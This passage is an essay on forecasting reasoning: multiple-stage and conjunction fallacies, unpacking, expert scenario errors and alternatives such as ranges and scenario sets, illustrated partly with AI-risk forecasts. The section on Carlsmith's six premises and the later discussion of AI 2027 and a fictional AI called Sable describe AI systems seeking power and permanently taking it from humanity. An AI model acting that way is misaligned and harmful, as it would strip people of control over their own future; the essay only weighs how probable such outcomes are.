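Forecasters can also multiply probabilities too readily. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Six 50 percent chances multiply to about 1.6 percent.

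By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to describe what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone breaks an event into stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number. He identified three mistakes that usually cause it:

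- People don't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect success at the earlier stages.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the same result.
- They avoid probabilities close to 100 percent, so every extra stage pushes the answer down.

The book with the shared premise shows how large the first mistake can be. Each of its claims starts with a 25 percent chance of being true, but each one that comes true makes the premise more likely, which raises the chance of the next. If the first claim comes true, the second has a 34 percent chance. If that also comes true, the third has a 49 percent chance, and if all three do, the fourth has a 61 percent chance. The chance that all four are true is therefore 2.5 percent, about six times the 0.4 percent you would get by treating the claims as independent.

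Trump's early victories were similar evidence. A candidate who has survived four stages may well have a strength the forecaster missed, and that strength will probably help in the fifth. Yudkowsky thought people find it hard to adjust for this in advance, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, adds that Silver's sixth stage wasn't needed, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth that there was no fight at the convention. It also allows that Silver might not have been wrong to give Trump a low chance at the outset. Things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, so the nomination alone doesn't show that Silver's first estimate was bad. The gap between 25 and 75 percent in March is better evidence against his method.

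The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the third mistake. Suppose a claim has a 90 percent chance of being true. An opponent splits it into 24 smaller claims that must all hold, and gets people to give each one a 95 percent chance. If they treat the smaller claims as independent, they end up giving the original claim only a 29 percent chance. To get back to 90 percent, they would have to give each smaller claim about 99.6 percent, which sounds absurdly confident.

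Yudkowsky recommended never reasoning this way, and called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that he had made his probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because one seemed far likelier than the rest. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

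One commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 percent chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, that was probably because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also improve the odds of nearly every later step. With about thirty probabilities to adjust, Kaufman could easily have missed some of the necessary changes. But another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who remembered its best forecasters using the method all the time.

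The chain rule of probability is a theorem. A reader of the dialogue joked that some people had fallen for a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" and believed the equation was false. Anyone who objects to a small product therefore has to find a probability that is too low or a route to the outcome that the author left out.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known dispute of this kind is about AI. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) estimates the risk that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 using six premises, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares and Kokotajlo both reviewed the report and gave much higher figures.

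| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outdoes the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% | 77% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that people still want to use | 40% | 90% | 75% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% |
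| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| This destroys most of the future's potential value | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 44% |

Carlsmith had foreseen the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy. He warned that people may fail to update on earlier premises, and that adding premises tends to lower the final probability. He also called his result a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two for this. Kokotajlo allowed for much more. His overall estimate was 65 percent, although the probabilities he gave the premises multiply to 44 percent.

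As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares still worried that this figure mostly reflected the number of steps. If people give every step about 50 percent to avoid sounding too sure, the result is about 1.5 percent with six steps and 12.5 percent with three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between them.

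Soares then tested himself, getting 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with quick guesses for all six. He thought even these figures were too low. The eight-point drop suggests that splitting an argument can lower the answer even when the person splitting it is watching for the problem. But the drop is far too small to explain the gap between him and Carlsmith, which comes mainly from real disagreements, such as how hard it is to make AI safe.

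Soares suggested that a better check is to break the opposite conclusion into steps as well. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is only 22.5 percent. Soares offered these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. For example, mediocre researchers might still solve an easy problem.

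Carlsmith also argued that some claims do have many parts. Someone who predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should expect people to multiply the probabilities. Doing this well requires finding the parts that can vary separately. If Trump's chances at every stage depend mostly on whether he is a good campaigner, a forecaster should make his campaigning ability a separate premise, and still allow that a bad campaigner could win.

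Carlsmith treated his 5 percent as a rough estimate. When he chose low values for every premise, he got about 1 percent, and with high values he got about 40 percent. Drawing the values at random narrowed this range somewhat, since high and low values partly cancel, but he noted that this method misses some of the connections between premises. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

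The same argument recurred over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger of superintelligence. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the probability of disaster at 2.6 percent by splitting it into five stages, explaining that each stage's probability was conditional on the earlier stages having gone badly. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that stating this condition doesn't guarantee applying it properly. He also named routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, such as people using a well-behaved AI as a weapon, though the blogger had estimated misuse separately, at 8 percent.

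Harms showed that the method can just as easily produce pessimism. To survive a century with superintelligence, humanity has to survive each year of it. If someone gives each year a 99 percent chance of survival because that sounds reasonable, the chance of disaster within the century is 63 percent. The choice of which outcome to divide into steps therefore has a large influence on the answer.

People can also exaggerate a probability by listing many alternative routes to an event, an error named in the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. If something can happen in ten independent ways, each with a 10 percent chance, it has a 65 percent chance of happening. If each way really has a 3 percent chance, the overall chance is only 26 percent.

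### Which claims the objection defeats

The chain rule of probability implies that an entire detailed scenario is unlikely to happen, but most of its statements could still be true. To dispute that most are true, a critic has to show that the individual claims are unlikely or that a premise they share is weak.

The forecasts in *The Age of Em* share the premise that brain emulations, or ems, will arrive before other forms of human-level AI, and this is a much bigger problem than the number of forecasts. Recent progress in AI has made that premise less likely, which lowers the chance of hundreds of Hanson's forecasts at once. To refute his predictions about what would happen if ems did come first, critics still have to find faults in his reasoning, as Binder did with the claim that the economy would double monthly.

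The objection counts against the exact path in Kokotajlo's stories, but events may reach the same result another way. He told Collier that he had been totally wrong to expect useful AI assistants to come from training on games such as Diplomacy. Companies trained them on maths, coding and web research instead, but the assistants still arrived around the time he had predicted.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a similar distinction. Their book tells a story about an AI called Sable, and in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they accept that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. They say that Sable has many options and that all of them lead to the same end. The story's improbability doesn't refute this claim, but because the story follows only one route, they need a separate argument about the others to establish it.

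Anyone using a story to estimate the chance of its ending should therefore multiply the probabilities of only the steps that the ending requires, then add the chance of getting there by other routes. Including the theft of OpenBrain's best model makes *AI 2027* as a whole less likely, but companies could build AI that surpasses people even if no theft occurred.

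## Why a detailed picture seems more likely than it is

The theft of OpenBrain's best model may make *AI 2027* more convincing. Without the theft, readers might wonder how a Chinese company could stay only two months behind. Psychologists have found that people often think an event is more likely when they're given a cause for it, even though the event and the cause together can't be more likely than the event alone.

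### Adding a cause

In the best-known experiment on this subject, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. Almost nobody made it when told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman. With the description, people seem to judge how well each statement fits her, and feminism fits her much better than banking does.

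The details in a scenario are mostly causes and effects, so Tversky and Kahneman's questions about future events are more relevant. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates how likely various events were to happen in 1983. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. For each question, some people saw only the event, and others saw the same event with a cause.

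| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30 percent | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

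These are geometric means, a kind of average that stops a few very high answers from dominating. The forecasters who read about Poland gave a probability more than three times as high as the others did. Their figure should have been lower than the others', because an invasion was only one of the ways relations could break down. If half of all such breaks would follow an invasion of Poland, for example, their figure should have been half the others', and it was nearly seven times too high.

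Tversky and Kahneman thought that mentioning a cause has the most influence when the cause explains the event well, seems fairly likely itself, and would not have occurred to people anyway. High prices are an obvious reason to burn less oil, which may be why mentioning them made less difference. In another experiment, 171 students read about a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, whom the police were investigating again. Of the students asked how likely it was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked this above his being a drug addict. Among those asked instead about his killing an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did. He could have had other motives, such as revenge, so the second claim is less likely than the first. But a good scenario writer looks for causes like this, which seem plausible and which readers hadn't thought of.

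These experiments don't show how often people make the mistake in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the questions to produce it. Extra detail can make a statement less believable if the parts clash, and people did not make the mistake with "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby".

### Whether the forecasters made a mistake

The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned something from the question. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay "Burdensome Details", on the blog Overcoming Bias, imagined a case in which an invasion was the only likely reason for a break in relations and nobody would think of it until someone mentioned it. Forecasters who read about the invasion would then have had good reason to give a higher probability. The others would have been mistaken, because they failed to imagine how a break might happen.

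This is a good defence of the individual forecasters, none of whom contradicted himself. It also supports the use of scenarios, since a story can draw attention to a danger that people have underestimated. But the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. Relations did not break down in 1983, which is very weak evidence about an event to which both groups gave a probability below 1 percent.

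The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that many supposed errors of judgment disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman had seen this effect themselves. They asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second percentage can't be higher, but 65 percent of the students gave a higher figure for it. When the question was how many of 100 surveyed men fell into each group, only 25 percent of students made this mistake. When students also had to estimate how many of the 100 men were over 55, the figure fell to 11 percent.

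Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group includes the other. Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argued instead that "probable" in everyday speech can mean something like "plausible" or "what makes sense given the story", whereas "how many" is much less ambiguous. If students took the question about Linda to mean "which of these makes more sense, given what you know about her?", it was reasonable for them to choose the feminist bank teller.

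Some of the results are hard to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman also asked more than a hundred hospital doctors to rank how likely a patient was to have various symptoms. On average, 91 percent of them ranked a rare symptom combined with a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. Of the 62 doctors who answered a question about how they had read the rare symptom alone, 60 said they hadn't taken it to mean that the patient had no other symptoms.

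In another experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The instructions did not use the word "probable". One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could come up only if the first one did. Of the students playing for real money, 65 percent chose the longer sequence.

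The forecasters in Istanbul gave numerical probabilities, and each saw only one version of the event. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, those asked only about a break in relations can't have taken it to mean a break without an invasion, because they never saw the version that mentioned an invasion. The ambiguity of "probable" may therefore explain a good part of the answers about Linda, but it explains much less of the answers about Poland.

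### Imagining and unpacking

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. Carroll then asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had previously been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ.

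Some of Carroll's students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. He concluded that the event seemed more likely because it had become easier to picture. The football result suggests this effect has limits. People may be less easily swayed when predicting a whole season's results than when predicting one memorable event.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a more general explanation, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call this kind of rewording *unpacking*. In their theory, each description has some amount of *support*, which is how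 strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(*H*) is the support for one hypothesis and *s*(*A*) is the support for the alternative, the judged probability of the first is

P(*H*, *A*) = *s*(*H*)/(*s*(*H*) + *s*(*A*)).

Suppose accidental death has a support of 1, and all other causes of death together have a support of 9. People will then put the chance that a particular death was an accident at 10 percent. If a list of types of accident raises the support for accidental death to 2, the judged chance rises to 18 percent. If a detailed list of the other causes instead raises their support from 9 to 15, the judged chance falls to about 6 percent. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it.

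The formula has exceptions. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them will add up to 100 percent. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found some totals above 100 percent and some below in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

A hundred pages on how AI leads to disaster make that possibility much easier to picture, while everything else may get only the words "or something different happens". According to the theory, readers will then give disaster a higher probability, even if they have learned nothing about the alternatives. The mistake can be worse than with the list of accidents, because each new turn in a story makes the whole story less likely, whereas listing accidents leaves the true probability unchanged.

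### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether thinking through scenarios improves forecasts. He collected predictions from political experts for almost 20 years and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. In one exercise, experts first gave probabilities for simple outcomes, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada. They then split these outcomes into many specific scenarios, with different election and referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility, and gave each one a probability. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the first probabilities added up to 1, as they should, but the second set added up to 1.58 on average.

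Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. The foxes were normally the better forecasters, but in this exercise they made the larger error, and their probabilities added up to 2.09. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most prone to this error. The hedgehogs scoffed at the odder possibilities, which kept them from taking too many seriously.

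An open-minded expert may slightly overestimate how likely each imagined scenario is. This is awkward for scenario writing, because someone who knows the subject and can think of many ways for something to happen seems like the ideal author.

Researchers usually end an exercise of this kind by asking people to adjust their probabilities until they add up to 1, but this does not restore their original estimates. Suppose an expert begins with a 20 percent chance that Canada breaks up and an 80 percent chance that it doesn't. After considering many routes to each outcome, she assigns a total of 60 percent to breaking up and 98 percent to staying together. Dividing both figures by 1.58 makes them add up to 100 percent, but the chance of a break-up is now 38 percent. After making such adjustments, Tetlock's foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

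In this exercise and a similar one on the Japanese economy, the experts had raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. Because Tetlock could compare the forecasts with what happened, his results are better evidence that imagining causes can make people less accurate than the answers about Poland are. But he had only two topics, and on one of them, Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If a few more had voted the other way, the same experts might have looked unusually far-sighted.

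Later evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, is more encouraging. Its organisers gave people less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their decisions. The scenario course taught people to consider best and worst cases and to make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100 percent. Thinking in scenarios may therefore do little harm to forecasters who keep the alternatives in view from the start, but someone who reads a single long story usually has nothing to remind them of the alternatives.

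### Critics of detailed scenarios

In "Burdensome Details", Yudkowsky recalls talking to someone captivated by a futurist's theory that universes reproduce through black holes, that advanced civilisations make the black holes, and that universes have evolved to produce such civilisations. Yudkowsky replied that universes are more likely to reproduce for any reason at all than in this particular way. The other person had taken each extra claim as support for the theory, when each was one more thing that had to be true. Evidence that universes reproduce would not be evidence for the other claims.

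Yudkowsky advises readers to take each detail separately and ask how the author knows it. If a story about a future war has China refusing to obey an arms agreement, they should ask why China and not some other country. This is a good way to judge how likely the story is. Hanson's readers can do it fairly easily because he gives reasons and references for many of his claims.

But another commenter on the essay argued that most people who describe the future in detail mean that something like their description will happen, not that every detail will come true. The events of *Frankenstein* have almost no chance of occurring as Mary Shelley wrote them, but the novel makes the danger of reckless experiments easier to understand than a general warning would. The commenter also acknowledged that some readers might mistake the fictional details for the point.

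A related defence treats a scenario as one sample from a wide range of possible futures. A sample can include things that an average leaves out. If it rains at 30 of Anna's next hundred garden parties, the average is 0.3 downpours per party, but every real party has either rain or no rain. Someone who wants to know what a party is like will learn more from a description of one whole party than from the averages. But one sample can't show how much the others differ from it. Authors also choose a coherent story rather than a random sample, and real events are often messier.

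In 2008 the energy researchers Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that as the storyline of a long-range energy scenario gains detail, most people find it more probable and have more trouble thinking of other routes to the same outcome. Analysts had often used such storylines, without assigning them probabilities, to show how uncertain the future was. Morgan and Keith thought this practice tended instead to make people underestimate the range of what could happen.

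Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, applied the same research to stories about AI and war, which governments had begun to commission. They warned that a vivid scenario will seem more likely the more events it contains. They also expected planners to anchor on a single scenario, starting from it and adjusting too little. Planners who are offered several scenarios may still fix on one of them.

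Montgomery and Nelson's best example is from the Cold War. In 1960, 90 percent of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Nancy Kanwisher, whose work they cite, argued that planning for a surprise attack encouraged the military to keep weapons ready for launch at very short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. The scenarios could do harm even if planners did not believe a surprise attack was probable, because planners spent most of their time on them.

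### Hanson's textbook style

In his review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander granted that Hanson was "not explicitly overconfident". Hanson expected to inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his assumptions held, and at least 10 percent overall. Alexander still found it weird to see someone predict the far future in so much detail, with two pages on the swear words that ems might use. Hanson wrote about cooling pipes and love affairs in the same professorial monotone, and at some point Alexander began to wonder whether the whole book was a joke.

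Hanson chose this style to avoid thinking about the future too abstractly, and he hoped his book would sound more like a history text or a business casebook than like science fiction. The style probably helped him notice practical questions that a novelist would skip. But readers have learned to trust the flat, confident tone that historians use for events that have already happened, and Hanson used the same tone for guesses he held quite loosely.

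Alexander's reaction also shows that detail does not always make a scenario more convincing. The students who read about Linda accepted a detail because it fitted her description, whereas Alexander noticed how much Hanson was claiming and became suspicious. Readers of the same scenario may therefore err in either direction, by trusting it too much or dismissing it too readily.

### What the writers of *AI 2027* admit

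AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, accepts much of this criticism. Its post on testing policies with scenarios lists "illusory confidence" among the drawbacks: writing a concrete story may make someone more confident in it while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. The group thought some of this was unavoidable, but that writing a scenario still clears up more confusion than arguing in the abstract, and that outside reviewers can help find what remains.

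The team named anchoring as perhaps the biggest risk. They explained in a footnote that after writing one future in painstaking detail, an author can imagine it more easily than all the unwritten ones, and so may overestimate its chances. Carroll's students had only imagined an election result, whereas people who write a long scenario may spend months on theirs. Reviewers help less with anchoring than with gaps in the plot. They may notice a missing step, but because they too spend their time thinking about the same story, they may overlook a different one.

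The scenario form also makes it hard to show which parts the authors are sure of. The team pointed out that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the story. The authors have to choose one path, so a guess looks the same as a well-supported trend.

### How readers took *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* presented its scenario as its authors' best guess, so readers who took it as a forecast were right about what kind of work it was. They could still misjudge how confident the authors were, or what the authors wanted people to do.

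Some readers judged the scenario as a whole separately from its parts. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' society, thought the full scenario was unlikely and only one among many, but found its basic elements individually plausible. *AI 2027* may be easier than a novel to read this way, because its footnotes and supplements discuss many of the elements separately.

According to *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, people broadly received the AI 2027 scenario as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. Its example is JD Vance, the American vice president, who told the interviewer Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. This shows that the scenario reached very senior people, but not how likely Vance thought it was or whether it changed his views. The complaint is still plausible. Chinese spies stealing an AI model are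 easier to remember than the paragraphs on how an AI might acquire the wrong goals, so a reader could come away mainly wanting to beat China, when the authors had hoped for something closer to the opposite.

These reactions come from a few people, most of whom cared enough to write about the scenario. People who only heard about it may have remembered little more than the year in the title. The authors' later note about the year suggests they thought many people had misunderstood it.

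### Whether disclaimers help

A general warning probably does little to make a vivid story seem less likely. In the smuggler question, Tversky and Kahneman reminded students that other possibilities existed, but the added motive still made the killing seem more likely. In another version of the Linda question, they replaced "bank teller" with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to make clear that the simpler statement included the other one. Even so, 57 percent of students rated the feminist bank teller as more probable.

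Changing the task worked better. Asking for numbers of men and asking separately about those over 55 cut the error on the heart attack question from 65 percent to 11. This suggests putting specific numbers in a scenario, next to the events they concern. Readers learn almost nothing about how likely the theft of OpenBrain's model is from the statement "This is only one possible future." If the authors wrote that they expected such a theft in 40 out of 100 futures, and a theft by China in early 2027 in only five, readers could see how much less likely the detailed version is. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be guesses too, but readers would find it harder to overlook the 60 futures without such a theft.

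Where a disclaimer appears also matters. In an exchange with an *AI 2027* co-author, one critic agreed that the scenario contained enough statements of uncertainty but complained, much as titotal did about the data and graphs, that its academic form contradicted them. More warnings in the research supplements would not help, since most people never read that far.

Disclaimers still help people hold an author to what he claimed. Without Hanson's figures of 30 and 10 percent, Alexander could not have separated the confidence Hanson stated from the confidence his style suggested. But strong disclaimers can also mislead readers. The author in that exchange had hesitated to add more because some people might conclude that the forecast was useless, when the author thought it was quite informative.

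## Ranges, sets of scenarios and robust plans as alternatives

An author who worries that a vivid story will mislead readers can publish a probability forecast instead. A forecast has no story to sway them, and anyone can score its accuracy once the outcome is known.

### Ranges and probability forecasts

One common scoring rule is the *logarithmic score*, ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The score is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and it becomes more negative the lower *p* was. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

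Suppose Ruth and Omar each forecast the year of an event that will happen at some point in the next hundred years. Ruth has no idea when, so she gives each year 1 percent. She scores ln 0.01, or −4.61, whatever happens. Omar puts half his probability on one ten-year window, which gives each year in it 5 percent, and spreads the other half over the remaining 90 years, at about 0.56 percent each. He scores −3.00 if the event falls in the window and −5.19 if it doesn't. Compared with Ruth, he gains 1.61 in the first case and loses 0.59 in the second. If *q* is the real chance that the event falls in the window, he does better on average when

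1.61*q* > 0.59(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is more than about 27 percent.

Omar can therefore be overconfident and still beat Ruth on average: he gave the window a 50 percent chance, but the real chance could be as low as 30 percent. If he had put 90 percent on the window, the real chance would have to be above 50 percent for him to beat her. If he had put 100 percent on it and the event fell outside, his score would be minus infinity, and anyone who treats a dated scenario as certain takes the same risk.

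Ruth's forecast is very wide, but it is precise. It commits her to a 10 percent chance for each decade, so someone who disagrees can offer her a bet. "It may happen sooner than people think" is vague, because nobody can score it. Her even spread is less neutral than it looks, because she first had to accept the hundred-year range. If she had spread her probability evenly over a thousand years, she would have given the coming century only 10 percent.

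Most people's ranges are too narrow. Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, summarised 21 studies in which people answered more than 10,000 questions with ranges that should have missed the truth 2 percent of the time but missed it much more often. Groups may make this worse. Morgan found that climate panels working towards a consensus often seemed to produce narrower ranges than scientists gave when he asked them individually, so he recommended questioning panel members separately before they start work together.

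Forecasters with a long record can use their past errors to correct for this. Schweizer reports in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* that long-term forecasts of American energy demand had been nearly 75 percent too high on average. One of Morgan's students used the errors in official American coal forecasts to work out how wide their ranges should have been, and got considerably wider ranges than the official scenarios covered. Nobody can do this for ems, because there are no past forecasts of em wages to compare with actual wages.

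### Sets of scenarios

Another alternative is to write several scenarios, a method the oil company Shell made famous. *The Scenario Planning Paradox* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) recounts that in 1967 Shell launched a study of the year 2000, and by 1972 it had made scenarios a firm part of its planning. The best-known version of the method, which the consultant Peter Schwartz popularised in a 1991 book, uses a grid with two axes.

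In the steps Lempert and colleagues describe, a group starts with a decision, such as whether to build a factory. It lists the outside forces that could affect the result, then ranks them by how important and how uncertain they are. The forces that rank high on both become the axes along which the scenarios differ. If Anna did this for her garden party, she would leave out the price of lemons, which is uncertain but unimportant, and the time of sunset, which is important but known. That leaves the weather and the number of guests, and two possibilities for each give her four parties to describe. She would then name each one, test her plans against all four, and decide which early signs to watch for.

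A set of scenarios should cover a wide range of the main uncertainties and disagreements, and each scenario should be internally consistent. In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, Hanson adds that scenarios should describe settled conditions, not transitions. Lempert and colleagues want a set to include both comfortable and challenging futures, because decision-makers often reject a single projection that they dislike. They credit scenarios with helping Shell respond quickly when oil prices collapsed in the early 1980s, since its managers had already thought through that possibility.

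The choice of axes can still leave out important futures. Before RCP8.5, climate researchers used 40 scenarios from the IPCC, grouped into four families along two axes. One axis ran from a more integrated world to a more regional one, and the other from economic to environmental priorities. Lempert and colleagues note that this was a United Nations consensus report and that it included no deeply unpleasant futures. Schweizer later checked how well the assumptions in each scenario fitted together and found that some scenarios were much more consistent than others, although the IPCC had presented them as equally plausible. She also found perfectly consistent futures whose emissions might exceed anything in the report.

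The climate scientist Stephen Schneider urged the IPCC to attach probabilities to these scenarios, arguing that people who had to judge the danger would otherwise work out their own. The IPCC declined and expressed no preference among the scenarios.

Critics also complain that the method has little theory or evidence behind it. In 2001 one reviewer described "methodological chaos", and a year later another called the state of the field's theory "dismal". Spaniol and Rowland show that researchers have repeated these two complaints ever since, usually before adding to the confusion with a new theory or a new classification of methods. They argue that if the complaints are right, the field needs far more testing to choose between existing methods.

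Such testing is difficult because clients own most scenario studies and keep them private. Much of the published evidence comes from people who practise the method. Philip Tetlock wrote that consultants, when pressed for proof, had offered only anecdotes that made them look good. The story about Shell has this weakness too. To learn whether scenarios helped, we would need to know how many companies wrote scenarios and then handled the fall in oil prices badly, and how many did well without them.

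### Nine questions about AI

Two axes are also very few for a subject like AI. Bishop and colleagues point out that the grid is the simplest case of a more general method, *morphological analysis*, which allows any number of uncertainties, each with any number of outcomes. Five uncertainties with three outcomes each give 243 combinations.

In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method for a set of AI scenarios. Its team began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important for policy and fairly independent of one another. They dropped job losses, for example, because those would largely follow from how well AIs could work on their own. They turned each remaining factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether the United States, the European Union and China would sign a binding safety agreement.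 Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers.

The team then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. A few judgments eliminated many of the combinations. For instance, the team ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. Excluding one pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. If governments would race for some other reason, such as military uses of AI, that one mistaken judgment leaves all of those futures out of the set.

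The team left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They said they did this because policymakers had more to learn from stories about misuse, not because such futures were unlikely. The share of the stories that end badly therefore does not indicate how likely a bad ending is. The team considered giving each story a probability but decided against it.

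Outside experts improved the set of scenarios. The first drafts assumed that a race between governments would lead to open conflict. After reviewers suggested that countries might instead settle into a long standoff, the team wrote both endings. Kokotajlo could have added a standoff branch to a single story, but a set makes it easier to keep both possibilities in mind.

### Listing the ways to reach an extreme

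Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines make people underestimate the range of what could happen. As a remedy, they proposed that analysts start with the quantity that matters for a decision, such as electricity demand in 2050, and list all the developments that might make it very high or very low. Analysts would estimate the range only after others had repeatedly criticised the lists. Listing many routes to each extreme makes people less likely to forget the ones that nobody has turned into a story.

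Morgan adds a mathematical reason for working with ranges. If a quantity varies continuously, the probability of any exact value is zero, and so is the probability of any exact path over time. Analysts can instead give a probability to an interval, such as demand between 5,000 and 6,000 terawatt-hours.

Schweizer, then Morgan's student, tried this on American electricity demand. In her high case, summers become much hotter, water runs short in the West, and people switch their cars and heating to electricity, while efficiency improves no faster than before. Plug-in hybrids alone add about 40 percent to demand, extra air conditioning about 10 percent and heat pumps about 8 percent. In her low case, the climate barely changes and better efficiency saves 40 percent of the electricity people would otherwise use. *Bounding US electricity demand in 2050* (Schweizer and Morgan, 2016) gives a range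 of 3,100 to 17,000 terawatt-hours. The official projections Schweizer looked at covered a much narrower range and allowed for no significant technological change by 2030.

Even a range whose top is more than five times its bottom gives a power company reason not to commit itself to either extreme. The range can also turn out to be right when the list of uses behind it is incomplete. Schweizer's summary lists cars, heating, cooling, desalination and industry as new uses of electricity, but not data centres for AI. If data centres use a great deal of power and fewer people buy electric cars, demand could still fall well inside her range.

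The same approach would have changed some of Hanson's conclusions. For the doubling time of the em economy, tiny machines and factories that never close would go on the fast list, and poor ores and construction delays on the slow list. The range might run from one month to three years. Faster growth calls for faster ems, which have to be closer together to meet without delays. The greatest distance between them could therefore be anything from 12 kilometres, which would require them to share a city, to 450 kilometres, which would let them live in different countries.

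But someone has to know which quantity to ask about. Few people would have thought to estimate how far apart two ems can live before Hanson described how ems work and meet.

### Running a plan through many futures

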